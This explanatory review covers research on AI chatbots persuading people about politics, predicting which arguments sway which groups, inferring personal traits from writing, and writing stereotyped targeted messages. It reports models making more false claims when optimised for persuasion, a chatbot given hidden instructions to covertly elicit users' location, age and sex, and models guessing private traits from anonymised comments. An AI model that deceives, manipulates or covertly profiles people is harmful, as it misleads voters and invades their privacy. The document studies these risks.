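Hackenburg's teams attribute most of these results to claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a message or conversation. In the expert contest, unrestricted models made about 37 such claims per conversation, slowed models made about 12, and the debaters made far fewer.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, claim density accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant difference between models and humans. In the *Science* experiments, prompts that produced more claims also tended to persuade better. Each extra claim went with a gain of about 0.3 points, although the correlation of 0.77 had a wide margin of error, from 0.09 to 0.99.

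This correlation can't show that the claims did the persuading, because a model that makes more claims also writes more words and may be better in other ways. The speed limit is stronger evidence because the researchers imposed it at random, so it must have caused the slowed models to lose 4.2 points. People also gave the slowed models much lower ratings for how strong their arguments were and how much people learned from them. Ratings for enjoyment and feeling understood fell only about half as much. But the limit shortened the messages, slowed the replies and reduced the number of claims all at once, so any of these changes could have caused the drops.

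The coached debaters' results don't fit the explanation well. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies that the debaters made between four and five. The slowed models made about 12, yet the two groups were equally persuasive.

Going from 37 claims to 12 lowered the models' effect by 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points for each halving. By a rough calculation at that rate, the slowed models should have beaten the coached debaters by about 3.5 points. The measured difference was zero, with a margin of error of less than 2 points either way, so the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps the debaters chose better facts, or people found it irritating to wait a minute and a half for a chatbot.

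A large number of claims could persuade someone in several ways. Each claim might add a little. People might take a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case without thinking much about any of them. Or a long list might be more likely to include the one argument a particular person finds convincing. Hackenburg and colleagues could not tell which of these explanations is right.

The last possibility matters most for tailoring. If a model makes 37 claims about a housing policy, some will probably appeal to renters, some to homeowners and some to people who worry about the countryside, even if the model knows nothing about its reader. A generic conversation would then contain much of what a tailored one could offer. Tailoring would add more to a short message, such as a leaflet with room for only two arguments.

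### Persuasion and accuracy

In the *Science* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had a model with web search check 466,769 claims made by the persuading models, and it rated 81% as more accurate than not. Its scores agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

But changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. That version was also about 13 percentage points less accurate overall than the less persuasive August 2024 version. The reward model lowered the Llama models' accuracy by only about 2 points. In the most persuasive combinations, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

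The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims. The researchers told one Llama model to make things up, and it made more false claims without becoming more persuasive. This conflicts with the 2024 Anthropic study, in which the prompt that allowed invented facts produced the most persuasive arguments. That study was much smaller and used single messages, so the newer result deserves more weight.

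A false claim seems to persuade about as well as a true one. In the expert contest, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. People were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. Whether they thought a partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of that partner's claims that were false.

In the election experiments, models supporting right-leaning candidates also made more false claims than those supporting left-leaning ones. This happened "even under explicit instructions to remain truthful", according to a commentary by Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai quoted in Nature Asia. David Rand, a senior author of both the *Science* and the election papers, said in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission".

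### How long the effects last

Much of the persuasive effect fades. In the *Science* experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the election experiments, about a third remained after more than a month, according to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*.

Hackenburg and colleagues waited longer. They contacted everyone from the expert contest again in September 2026, and 2,782 people from the policy experiments answered, five to ten months after their conversations. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, leaving the models 1.5 points ahead. The researchers could not distinguish the humans' remaining effect from zero. In the donation experiment, they gave people another £1 about four and a half months later and found no detectable effect from either the model or the canvassers.

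An effect of 1.9 points months after a single 14-minute chat is still notable. It is also evidence that people had changed their minds rather than just given the answer the researchers seemed to want, since few would remember that answer for so long. But fading makes small gains even harder to detect. If tailoring added 1 point at first and faded at the same rate, only about 0.15 points would be left.

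### Different groups of people

Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether the models' average lead of several points held across different groups. They divided people by 14 demographic, political and psychological characteristics, which gave 49 subgroups. The models had a statistically significant lead over the human persuaders in 45 of them, by 3.3 to 9.0 points.

Only two of the characteristics, knowledge of the issue and initial opinion, clearly changed the size of the lead. The lead was larger among people who knew less about the issue. It was 8.7 points among people fairly opposed to the position and 3.7 among people fairly favourable to it, who had less room to move. Neither characteristic is demographic, so a campaign that knew only people's age, sex and religion could have predicted little about where a model had the biggest advantage over a human.

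Different groups may still respond to different arguments. The researchers measured the models' lead over humans in each group, and that lead can be steady even if both models and humans do much better with some groups than with others. The models could also choose different facts in every conversation, so a pensioner worried about heating bills and a student worried about rent might both have moved by 12 points after hearing quite different cases for the same policy.

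## Can a model tell which argument will persuade which group?

A campaign that already has several arguments can target people without writing new ones, by sending each group in its audience the argument it expects to work best. It can choose by guesswork or with a statistical model trained on survey data. A language model might be able to choose just by reading the arguments and a description of the audience.

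### How much a campaign can gain

The gain from targeting is the average effect when each group gets its best message, minus the effect of the best single message for everyone. If group g makes up a share w(g) of the audience, and message m moves that group by e(m, g) points, then

gain = Σ w(g) × [largest e(m, g) for that group] − largest value of [Σ w(g) × e(m, g)] for any one message

where Σ means adding up over all the groups. The gain is zero if every group ranks the messages in the same order, even if some groups move much further than others.

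Suppose a campaign on housing has two messages and an audience split equally between renters and homeowners.

| | Renters | Homeowners | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message A | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Message B | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |

The best single message is A, which moves people by 4 points on average. Sending A to the renters and B to the homeowners moves them by 5, so perfect targeting gains 1 point. But if the campaign gets every match wrong, the average falls to 2.5. A predictor that matches people correctly with probability p therefore achieves

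5p + 2.5(1 − p)

Matching messages to people beats sending everyone message A, which gets 4 points, only if p, the probability of a correct match, is above 0.6. A campaign that matches people by tossing a coin gets 3.75 points. One that is right 70% of the time gets 4.25, an improvement of 0.25 points over message A and a quarter of what perfect matching would add.

The result also depends on which mistakes the predictor makes. Sending the wrong message loses 3 points with renters and 2 with homeowners. A predictor that is always right about renters and right about only 20% of homeowners is still correct 60% of the time overall, but achieves 4.2 points instead of 4.

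A campaign has to estimate these effects from noisy data. If it tests ten equally good messages on two groups, luck will probably make a different message look best in each, and the formula will show a gain that doesn't exist. To avoid this, researchers choose the messages using one set of people and measure the gain on another.

### Predictors trained on people's responses

Ben Tappin and colleagues did this in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023). MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* describes the design. In the first phase, more than 23,000 people took part in experiments on two policies, an immigration bill and universal basic income. A control group got basic information about the policy, and everyone else watched one of many video ads about it. The researchers trained a machine learning model on the results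 to predict which ad would work best on whom.

In the second phase, they randomly assigned over 5,000 people to a control group or to one of three strategies: seeing the advertisement that had done best overall, one picked at random, or the one the model had picked for them.

Targeting people by a single trait, such as party, was about 70% more effective than showing everyone the best advertisement. If the best advertisement moved people by 3 points, targeting would move them by about 5. The benefit varied a lot between the two policies. On immigration, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, targeted messages were more than twice as persuasive as the best single message.

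Tappin and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the campaign could choose between issues. They showed people professionally produced videos on several issues, all meant to move opinion to the left. This time targeting did no better than showing everyone one well-tested advertisement, although it clearly beat broadcasting untested advertisements.

The researchers tried targeting people by up to four traits, including age, ideology and moral values, and found that extra traits added nothing. This may be because the traits overlap. Someone's party already gives a good idea of their ideology and some idea of their moral values.

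Another possible reason is a shortage of data. Suppose 10,000 people are spread evenly over 20 advertisements, so that 500 people see each one. A trait with two values divides those 500 into groups of 250, but four such traits divide them into 16 groups of about 31. If opinions have a standard deviation of 15 points, a comparison of two advertisements among 250 people each can reliably detect a difference of about 4 points. With 31 people each, the difference has to be about 11 points to be detected reliably. Machine learning models reduce this problem by using data from one group to make predictions about others, but they can't remove it.

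Extra traits can help in other settings. In *Micro-targeting consumers to reduce consumptive externalities*, researchers matched messages to people choosing light bulbs. Matching on ten traits per person lowered the average energy intensity of the chosen bulbs by 0.01 compared with the best single message, which was about energy independence. Matching on twenty traits lowered it by 0.04. The researchers estimated that a reduction of 0.01 can cut energy use by more than 0.5%.

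*Does Microtargeting Work?* (Jacobs-Harukawa, 2021) tested targeted political advertising six days before the 2020 US presidential election. The first 1,416 participants each saw a randomly chosen advertisement from a set of five real ones attacking Joe Biden. A model trained on their answers then picked an advertisement for each of the next 845 people, using traits such as age, race, income and party.

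Across all participants, targeting had no detectable effect, but it seemed to work on people who belonged to neither party and had not yet voted. In this group of 586, the share who disliked Biden was 8.7 percentage points higher with targeting, and the share who intended to vote for him was 7.1 points lower. The difference in voting intention was not statistically significant in one of the checks.

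Jacobs-Harukawa compared targeting with random advertisements, not with the best single one. A campaign can beat random advertisements without targeting, by showing everyone a good one. Jacobs-Harukawa therefore separated the benefit of better matching from that of showing stronger advertisements more often, and attributed 98% of the effect to matching. The model had used all five advertisements about equally often, so it could have gained little by favouring the strongest.

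That calculation can overstate the benefit of matching, as the housing example shows. Sending messages at random moves people by 3.75 points, and perfect matching moves them by 5. Because perfect matching still sends each message to half the audience, Jacobs-Harukawa's method would attribute the whole gain of 1.25 points to matching. But sending everyone message A would achieve 0.25 points of that gain. Jacobs-Harukawa also selected advertisements that suited different audiences, with none clearly the best overall, which is about the most favourable case for targeting.

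### When groups move in parallel

Other political scientists have found little variation in persuasive effects that targeting could exploit. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck (2020) ran 59 experiments on US presidential campaign advertisements. The effects were small on average and differed little from person to person or from one advertisement to another.

Political scientists use the term parallel persuasion when an argument moves groups with different opinions in the same direction by the same amount. Suppose conservatives start at 30 on a 100-point scale of support for a policy and liberals start at 60. If both read the same argument and finish at 34 and 64, each group has moved four points and the gap between them is still 30. Campaigners can easily miss this because they assume that people with different opinions need different arguments.

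The psychologist Tom Stafford argues in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor* that people are bad at setting aside their own reaction to an advertisement when they judge how it will affect others. His example is Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign, whose young, progressive staff may have mistaken what appealed to them for what would appeal to swing voters. A campaign that matches messages to groups by instinct could easily fall below the 60% it needs in the housing example.

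Tappin's 70% advantage for targeting can be reconciled with Coppock's near-uniform effects. If the best single advertisement moves people by 1 point and a targeted one moves them by 1.7, targeting is 70% more effective, but most experiments are too small to detect the 0.7-point difference. The policy also matters. Immigration divides Americans by party, so targeting might improve persuasion more on that issue than on most others.

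The expert contest's similar results across subgroups are weaker evidence of parallel persuasion, since the models could use different arguments with different people.

### Asking a language model to judge

The predictors described so far need responses from hundreds or thousands of people before they can choose anything. Using a language model would be much cheaper if it could predict whom a new argument would persuade. A campaign could test the argument on simulated readers, but in ordinary simulations their opinions do not change the way people's do. It could also ask the model directly whom the argument would persuade.

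Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues tested this in *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (2024). They used data that Esin Durmus and Claire Cardie had collected in 2018 from debate.org, a now-closed website where users debated in writing and other users voted on the debates. The full collection has 78,376 debates and 195,724 votes. Voters chose "Pro", "Con" or "Tie" to say which side made the more convincing arguments, which side they had agreed with before the debate, and which they agreed with afterwards. Many had also filled in profiles with their positions on 48 political issues and details such as their age, education, religion and party.

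Rescala and colleagues selected 833 debates about politics and wrote a clear proposition for each, because users' titles often left it unclear what the two sides were defending. They then gave four models, all now long out of date, three tasks:

- read a debate and decide which side argued more convincingly
- read a voter's demographic traits and predict the voter's opinion before the debate
- read both the traits and the debate, and predict the voter's opinion afterwards.

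For the second and third tasks, they used 751 votes from 121 debates about abortion, gay marriage and capital punishment. They paid crowd workers to make the same predictions. For the first task, the human figure is how often an individual voter agreed with the majority. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| | Better debater | Opinion before | Opinion after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 24.9 | 41.6 | 41.2 |
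| Mistral 7B | 37.7 | 41.4 | 42.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 42.7 | 41.7 | 39.0 |
| GPT-4 | 60.5 | 42.8 | 44.4 |
| The four models combined | 61.9 | 45.9 | 46.9 |
| People | 60.7 | 39.3 | 39.9 |
| Random guessing | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |

GPT-4 was as good as an individual voter at picking the better debater, and far better than the other three models. Neither the models nor people were good at predicting opinions. The 33.3% expected from random guessing is also a low baseline. If "Pro" was the most common answer, always answering "Pro" would have scored higher without any information about the voters. Rescala and colleagues did not include that comparison.

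The profiles contained more useful information than these scores reflect. The researchers trained XGBoost, a conventional machine learning model, on voters' traits and their positions on the 48 issues. It predicted their opinions before the debate with 58.25% accuracy, though a table in the same paper gives 55.34%. Giving GPT-4 the 48 positions barely changed its accuracy, which went from 42.7% to 42.5%, or from 43.3% to 45.0% when it reasoned before answering.

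That is odd, because the 48 issues include abortion, gay marriage and the death penalty. Unless the researchers removed those entries, some profiles would have contained something close to the answer. XGBoost could learn from real votes which entries mattered, while the language models had to rely on what they already associated with each kind of person. The models also disagreed a lot, which is why combining their answers helped.

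Two other limitations are that people who argue on debate websites are not typical of the public and that the models might have seen some of the debates in training. GPT-4 could not reproduce the excerpts when the researchers asked it to complete 100 of them, but they accept that the models may still have seen some of the debates.

### Predicting an opinion is not predicting persuasion

Rescala and colleagues treated the third task as a stand-in for a model's ability to target arguments. But a model could do very well at it without recognising a persuasive argument. Suppose 90 of 100 voters finish a debate with the same opinion they started with. A model that ignores the debate and predicts each voter's original opinion will be right about those 90, but it won't help a campaign choose between two arguments.

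GPT-4's results fit this worry. It scored 42.8% before the debate and 44.4% after, a difference well within the margin of error. Reading the arguments seems to have added little to its guess about what that sort of person believes.

Predicting which voters changed their minds would be a better test, but it still wouldn't measure how much further someone would move after reading argument A than after reading argument B, which is what a campaign needs to know. Nobody can observe this difference for one person, because after reading one argument, they can't respond to the other as if they hadn't. Only an experiment with random assignment can estimate it, but debate.org users chose which debates to read.

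A model that predicts individuals' responses poorly may still be able to target groups, however. If 60% of renters respond better to message A, and the gain from getting the better message is the same size for everyone, a model that always picks A for renters will choose the right message for the group even though it is wrong about 40% of them. Group averages are also easier to predict because individual differences average out.

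Some newer models have had only moderate success at predicting opinions. In *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs*, Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues (2025) tested nine small, openly available models on the debate.org data. They turned votes into about 119,000 statements of agreement or disagreement by 5,775 users, then had the models predict each user's most recent opinions from demographic traits, earlier opinions, both or neither.

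The researchers scored the models with macro F1, which gives equal weight to the two possible answers. Guessing scores about 50%, so the results aren't comparable with those of Rescala and colleagues, whose voters had three options. Without any information about the user, the models averaged 50.5%. Demographic traits raised this to 56.0%, earlier opinions to 56.5%, and both together to 57.8%. The best model, Microsoft's Phi-4, reached 63.5% with both.

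In politics and religion, demographic traits helped a lot to predict people's opinions, and earlier opinions were not much better. In sports and entertainment, demographic traits helped little, and earlier opinions were much better. The politics result is useful to campaigns, which can find out voters' ages more easily than their opinions. But Malone and colleagues did not test whether any argument would change those opinions, and the largest model they used was small by the standards of late 2026.

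### Popular and polarising arguments

Kornilova, Argyle and Eidelman (2022), in *An Item Response Theory Framework for Persuasion*, separated arguments that appeal to everyone from arguments that appeal to only some people. They used item response theory, a method from exams that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty using only a record of who answered which questions correctly. They replaced the students with readers and the questions with arguments.

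In their main model, the probability that an argument succeeds with a particular reader is

1 / (1 + e^−(αφ − β))

Here α is the reader's position on a scale that the model infers. The argument's polarity, φ, measures how much its success depends on who is reading, and β is higher for arguments that are harder to accept.

If one reader has α = 1 and another has α = −1, an argument with φ = 0 and β = −0.5 has a 62% chance of persuading either of them. A polarising argument, with φ = 1.5 and β = 0, has an 82% chance with the first reader and an 18% chance with the second, an average of 50%. The first argument is therefore the better choice if both readers get the same one. Targeting them separately, with the polarising argument for the first reader and the other argument for the second, raises the average from 62% to 72%.

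If every argument had a polarity of zero, all readers would rank the arguments in the same order and there would be no gain from targeting. The same is true of the simpler Rasch model, which replaces αφ − β with α − β. Under this model, some readers can be easier to persuade than others, but the best argument is the same for everyone, so a campaign that used it to analyse its results could not detect a benefit from targeting.

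Kornilova and colleagues applied the full model to 6,320 debates from debate.org. It correctly predicted which side each voter would favour 62.6% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The model used no information from the voters' profiles, but the positions it estimated for them clearly separated liberals from conservatives. Popularity depended mostly on style and quality, while polarity depended mostly on the debater's own political positions, such as support for abortion rights. Features that strongly affected one usually had little effect on the other.

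The polarity result may have little to do with persuasion. People tend to vote for a debater they already agree with, so the model could have learned which side each voter was on.

The researchers' other main test used behaviour. They analysed emails from 328 organisations asking people to take political action, such as contacting a legislator, along with about two million records of whether recipients did so. The model was right 78.1% of the time, compared with 71.0% for a prediction based on how often each recipient had acted before. Without the popularity term, the model's accuracy fell to 75.0%. Emails that appealed to logic tended to do better, but organisations had not sent these emails at random, so their choice of recipients could explain some of the pattern.

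This method suits a charity with a long mailing list. It needs a history of messages to each recipient, but not their age or religion. Each recipient in the email data had received at least 15 messages. The method can use a new email's features to estimate how well it will do, but not with someone who has no history.

### Scoring persuasion strategies

*Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing whether a model can recognise what will change a particular person's mind. The test items came from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and mark any reply that changes their mind as successful. Each item paired a successful reply with an unsuccessful one from the same discussion, and the model had to identify the successful one.

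Showing a model both replies at once worked badly because the models tended to pick the second one whatever it contained. The researchers therefore had models score each reply separately. They looked for six strategies:

- attacking someone's reputation
- justifying a claim with an explanation or appeal
- oversimplifying the issue
- distracting from the topic
- calling on the reader to act or think in a certain way
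- using loaded or confusing language.

For each strategy, the model wrote an analysis of how the reply used it, then gave a score from 1 to 10. The simpler version picked the reply with the higher average score. In the other version, the researchers trained a small neural network on past results to combine the scores, so it could learn that some strategies matter more than others or even do harm.

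On 807 test pairs, models that scored a reply without seeing the original post were right 54% to 57% of the time, barely better than chance. Seeing the post raised this to between 59% and 62%. Averaging the six strategy scores gave 61% to 63%, and the trained version gave 61% to 65%. OpenAI's o3 did best, at 64.5%. With this many pairs, the margin of error is about 3 points either way, so some of these improvements could be luck.

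The improvement from seeing the original post suggests that a model can use what someone has written to judge what might persuade them, without being given their age, sex or party. But the model may have improved partly because seeing the post let it check whether a reply answered it.

The method also appeared to predict readers' final ratings (from 1 to 7) well in Anthropic's 2024 study. Its typical error was 0.82 points, compared with about 1.44 for the better of two simple prompts. But most of those readers had moved by one point or not at all, so always predicting no change might have worked about as well.

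Some strategies may work well or badly on nearly everyone. Moore and colleagues found that people changed their minds less when the persuader appealed to its own authority or someone else's, for instance by quoting a doctor. They found this in 32 of their own conversations and in 750 debates from an earlier study, although the evidence was fairly weak in both. A campaign could act on such a finding by removing these appeals from every message, without targeting anyone.

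An accuracy of 64.5% is above the 60% that the housing campaign needed, but the two figures measure different abilities. On Change My View, only the original poster decided which reply in each pair succeeded. If the successful reply would have convinced renters and homeowners alike, recognising it helps a campaign choose one message for everyone. To match messages to groups, a model would have to recognise when different arguments would persuade renters and homeowners.

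## How does a model write for a named group?

A campaign with no suitable message for renters can ask a language model to write one. Staff find out something about renters, put it into a prompt, and send out the text the model writes. For anything the prompt leaves out, the model relies on assumptions about renters from its training, some of which may be wrong or stereotyped.

### From traits to text

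A campaign can ask people about their traits, buy the data, look it up in a voter database, or infer it from what people write, buy or like online.

Software then adds the traits to a prompt template, a fixed set of instructions with gaps for details such as age, sex and region. The fixed part usually specifies the position to argue for and the length of the message. One template can be used to produce messages for a whole country because only the details in the gaps change.

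The model writes the message by repeatedly estimating which word is likely to come next, and the details in the prompt change those estimates. In an example from *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), a model might give "home" a high probability and "bananas" a low one after "Can you come", and the reverse after "Can you eat". Adding "retired" to a prompt might make "grandchildren" more likely and "career" less likely. The model picks partly at random among the likelier words, so the same prompt can produce a different message each time.

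Finally, the campaign delivers the message, perhaps on a screen or by letter. Nothing in this process checks that the traits were right. If a database lists a 30-year-old as retired, she will get a message about pensions.

### Inferring traits from writing

Researchers were training software to guess writers' age and sex long before ChatGPT. *SPARC* (2026) cites a 2013 competition as an early example. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) found that general-purpose language models could infer many more traits without special training. In one example, a writer complained about always getting stuck at an intersection waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 correctly placed them in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre.

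Staab and colleagues collected 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit users and labelled the users' traits by hand. GPT-4 was the best of nine models at guessing these traits from the comments, matching the labels 85.5% of the time with its first guess and 95.2% within three guesses. It matched 97.8% of the labels for sex, 86.2% for location, 78.3% for age, 67.8% for education and 62.5% for income. A prompt that uses several guessed traits is more likely to contain an error. If the errors are independent, GPT-4 would guess sex, age and education all correctly for only about 52% of people.

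These figures probably overstate how well the method would work on the general public. The researchers chose forums where people were likely to reveal personal details, and scored only the traits that a human labeller was at least "quite certain" about. The labellers also inferred these traits from people's posts, so a model could match a label and still be wrong about the person.

Even after a commercial tool had deleted the place names and other personal details it detected, GPT-4 got the location right about 55% of the time. Staab and colleagues also tested a chatbot with hidden instructions to find out users' location, age and sex. It guessed correctly 59.2% of the time, but the users were simulated, and real people might be more or less guarded. *Beyond PII* (2025) cites research suggesting that persuasive, humanlike chatbots lead people to disclose more than they intend.

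More recent work, including *SPARC*, also infers people's traits from transcribed speech, which could make a recorded phone call as useful to a campaign as a Reddit history.

Some inferences rely on stereotypes. In a sample output from *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026), a model guesses that someone who wrote fondly about old films is a woman, partly because of the text's "relatable and expressive tone". If a campaign put that guess into a prompt, a second model might write that person a message based on more stereotypes about women.

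### Where a model's picture of a group comes from

A model learns from its training text which traits and opinions tend to go together, just as it learns that "home" often follows "come". Nobody has to program it with facts about pensioners or churchgoers, because the text contains huge numbers of passages in which people's traits appear alongside their opinions, such as news reports about how churchgoers vote and forum posts by people who mention their grandchildren.

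Argyle and colleagues tested how well GPT-3 could predict a person's vote from a description of them. They gave it short first-person descriptions based on real respondents to US election surveys, with up to ten details such as race, age, party and church attendance. GPT-3 then completed a sentence about how that person had voted for president. Its answer matched the respondent's vote 85% of the time for 2012, 87% for 2016 and 89% for 2020.

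Much of this success came from information about people's party. GPT-3 was right about 97% of strong partisans, whose votes are easy to guess. For independents, who are often the people a campaign most wants to persuade, it was right only 59%, 62% and 53% of the time in the three elections, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

GPT-3 could also imitate how groups talk about each other. In another test, it listed four words to describe each party's supporters. Writing as a young, upper-class white man who was a strong Republican, it described Democrats as "Liberal", "Socialist", "Communist" and "Atheist". Judges thought a person had written 61.2% of GPT-3's lists and 61.7% of the lists people wrote. Argyle and colleagues warned that people could use models with this ability to target groups with misinformation, manipulation and fraud.

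### Typical members and real ones

Later research found that models often flatten groups, making their members look more alike than they are. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) summarises a study by James Bisbee and colleagues in which simulated answers could match the public's average but varied much less than people's real answers. Nearly half of the estimated relationships between variables also differed significantly from those in the human data.

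*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 45 models predict the spread of people's answers in surveys and psychology experiments. A model scored 0 if it did no better than assuming every answer was equally common, and 100 if its predictions were perfect. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Roughly speaking, if 70% of people supported a policy and 30% opposed it, a model with that score might predict 58% support.

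Scores fell when the researchers asked about a particular group instead of the whole population, by 9.9 points for groups defined by how religious they were, 5.0 for political groups, 1.5 for age groups and 1.2 for men and women. The researchers had chosen questions on which groups differed a lot, so the drop may be smaller on other topics. Hu and colleagues also found that instruction tuning, the post-training that makes a model follow instructions, improved predictions on questions where people mostly agreed but worsened them on the most divisive questions, which campaigns tend to care about.

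Those models are now old, but newer ones have similar problems. In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) had six models play people with given traits and answer 100 questions from each of two US surveys. For each real respondent, they found the simulated one with the most similar answers. They then compared how far apart these pairs' answers were with how far apart real respondents' answers were, focusing on the people who were hardest to match. A ratio of 1 would mean that the simulated people were as close a match as another sample of real people. The models' ratios ranged from 1.20 to 1.37, which means the simulated people were a worse match.

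Drawing each answer at random, in the same proportions as the real group's answers, produced ratios of 1.16 and 1.25. The comparison was unfair to the models because this method used the real answers, which the models didn't have. But the method ignored any connection between a person's answers, which models are supposed to capture.

Some models, such as Llama 3.3, clustered their simulated people around a few typical profiles. Others, including GPT-5.4 nano, produced combinations of answers unlike any real person's on the election survey. The larger GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly had better ratios than the smaller models, but they clustered their simulated people more tightly.

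Flattening also depends on how researchers question the model. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) found that asking a model directly for the spread of opinion in a group generally worked better than simulating members one at a time. Models asked directly made the opposite mistake, underestimating how much people with the same ideology agree, especially among liberals.

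Accuracy also varies across groups. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) cites a study of Singapore in which simulations were more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian people, and much less accurate for Malays aged 35 to 44. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) cites earlier work in which stereotyping was worst for marginalised groups and for people described by several group identities. Adding traits to a prompt may therefore produce a more detailed stereotype instead of a more accurate picture of the reader.

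More information about a person can help a model predict their views. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) describes an experiment in which models read two-hour interviews with people and then predicted their survey answers. The models were 85% as accurate as the people were at repeating their own answers when asked again. But few campaigns can interview each voter for two hours.

A model's rough picture of a group may still be good enough if it is right about most members. For example, if most pensioners worry about heating bills, an argument about heating bills would be relevant to most of them. But the model risks relying on a stereotype that most pensioners don't fit.

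### An audit of targeted climate messages

In *Who Gets Which Message?*, Islam (2026) tested what GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large 2.1 write when a prompt names a group. Each model wrote messages of about 50 words for men or women in one of four age groups: 18–24, 25–44, 45–64, and 65 and over. Half of the basic prompts asked for a message in favour of clean energy, and half asked for one in favour of fossil fuels.

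These basic prompts gave no other context. They covered two sexes, four age groups and two positions, for a total of 16 messages per model, or 48 in all. Each prompt in a larger set also included one of five US regions and a theme, such as patriotism, the economy or human health. There were five themes for fossil fuels and six for clean energy, which made 440 messages per model, or 1,320 in all.

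Some of the messages were crude. Mistral ended one for young women with the hashtag "#CleanEnergyQueen", and told men over 65 that clean energy would save them money for fishing trips.

**Vocabulary.** For the 48 messages without context, Islam counted words from lists associated with stereotypes, such as "confident" for assertiveness and "family" for home life. The odds ratio for a type of word is

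[(m + 1) / (M − m + 1)] ÷ [(f + 1) / (F − f + 1)]

Here m and f are the numbers of words of that type in the messages for men and for women, and M and F are the numbers of words from all the lists. The added 1s prevent division by zero. A ratio above 1 means the type was more common in messages for men.

| Model | Assertive | Masculine | Leadership | Professional | Ability | Feminine | Home and family |
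|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.03 | 2.01 | 1.70 | 1.15 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.3 | 1.44 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0.43 | 2.66 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral Large 2.1 | 4.20 | 1.14 | 1.14 | 3.58 | 1.14 | 0.44 | 0.43 |

All three models used more assertive words for men and more words about home and family for women. The other results were less consistent. For example, GPT-4o used more words about ability for women, while Llama used more of them for men.

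With only eight messages per sex from each model, a few words can change the ratio a lot. Three assertive words for men and none for women would be enough to produce a ratio of about 4. The word lists also count "man" and "guy" as masculine and "lady" and "woman" as feminine, so a message can score as stereotyped just for addressing its reader.

The age results without context are even less reliable. Islam reports that warm words were most common in messages for people over 65, but in the paper's table the ratios are highest for people aged 45 to 64, at 12.1 for GPT-4o, 10.5 for Llama and 7.0 for Mistral. The ratios for warmth are also well above 1 in every age group. Each ratio is supposed to compare one age group with the other three, and warm words can't be much more common in every group than in the rest, so something went wrong in the calculation.

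For the messages with context, Islam looked for the nouns and adjectives that most distinguished each group. In GPT-4o's messages, these included "trailblazer", "adventure" and "innovator" for men, and "comfort", "tradition" and "warm" for women. Islam then used numerical representations of word meanings to test which ideas these words were closest to. In all three models, the men's words were closer to career and power, and the women's to family and support. This was partly inevitable, because some of the women's words, such as "mother" and "child", were also on the list that defined "family".

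Nouns for the two younger age groups were closer to innovation, and nouns for the two older groups were closer to tradition. This was also true of all three models.

**Style.** Islam used one classifier to score the formality of the messages with context and another to score their emotions. All three models wrote less formally to people aged 18 to 24 than to any older group. Only Llama wrote significantly more formally to women than to men.

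In messages about future generations, Llama's average score for caring was 0.31 for women and 0.15 for men. GPT-4o's score for approval was 0.39 for men and 0.31 for women. Llama's messages about the economy were more optimistic in tone for young adults and more caring for people over 65.

Islam compared 28 emotion categories between the sexes, in two themes and three models, and found 25 significant differences. Chance alone would produce about eight, so some of the 25 are probably real, but others are likely to be flukes. Many are also tiny, such as the difference between nervousness scores of 0.0012 for women and 0.0008 for men.

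**Persuasive framing.** Islam's "Persuasion Bias Index" measures how assertive a message is. It adds together three scores:

- agency = (high-agency verbs − low-agency verbs) / (high-agency verbs + low-agency verbs)
- certainty = (certainty words − hedges) / (certainty words + hedges)
- commands = 0.1 × the number of commands

High-agency verbs present someone as active and in control. Certainty words include "will" and "must", and hedges include "might" and "could". A message with three high-agency verbs and one low-agency verb scores 0.5 for agency. If it also has one "will", no hedges and two commands, it scores 1 for certainty and 0.2 for commands, for a total of 1.7.

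The table shows the average index for the messages with context.

| Model | Women | Men | 18–24 | 25–44 | 45–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.3 | −0.01 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Mistral Large 2.1 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.32 |

Messages for men scored higher in all three models, although Mistral's difference could be due to chance. The most consistent difference was in certainty, where messages for men scored 0.12 to 0.14 higher. But messages for women contained slightly more commands, which doesn't fit the idea that models are simply more forceful with men.

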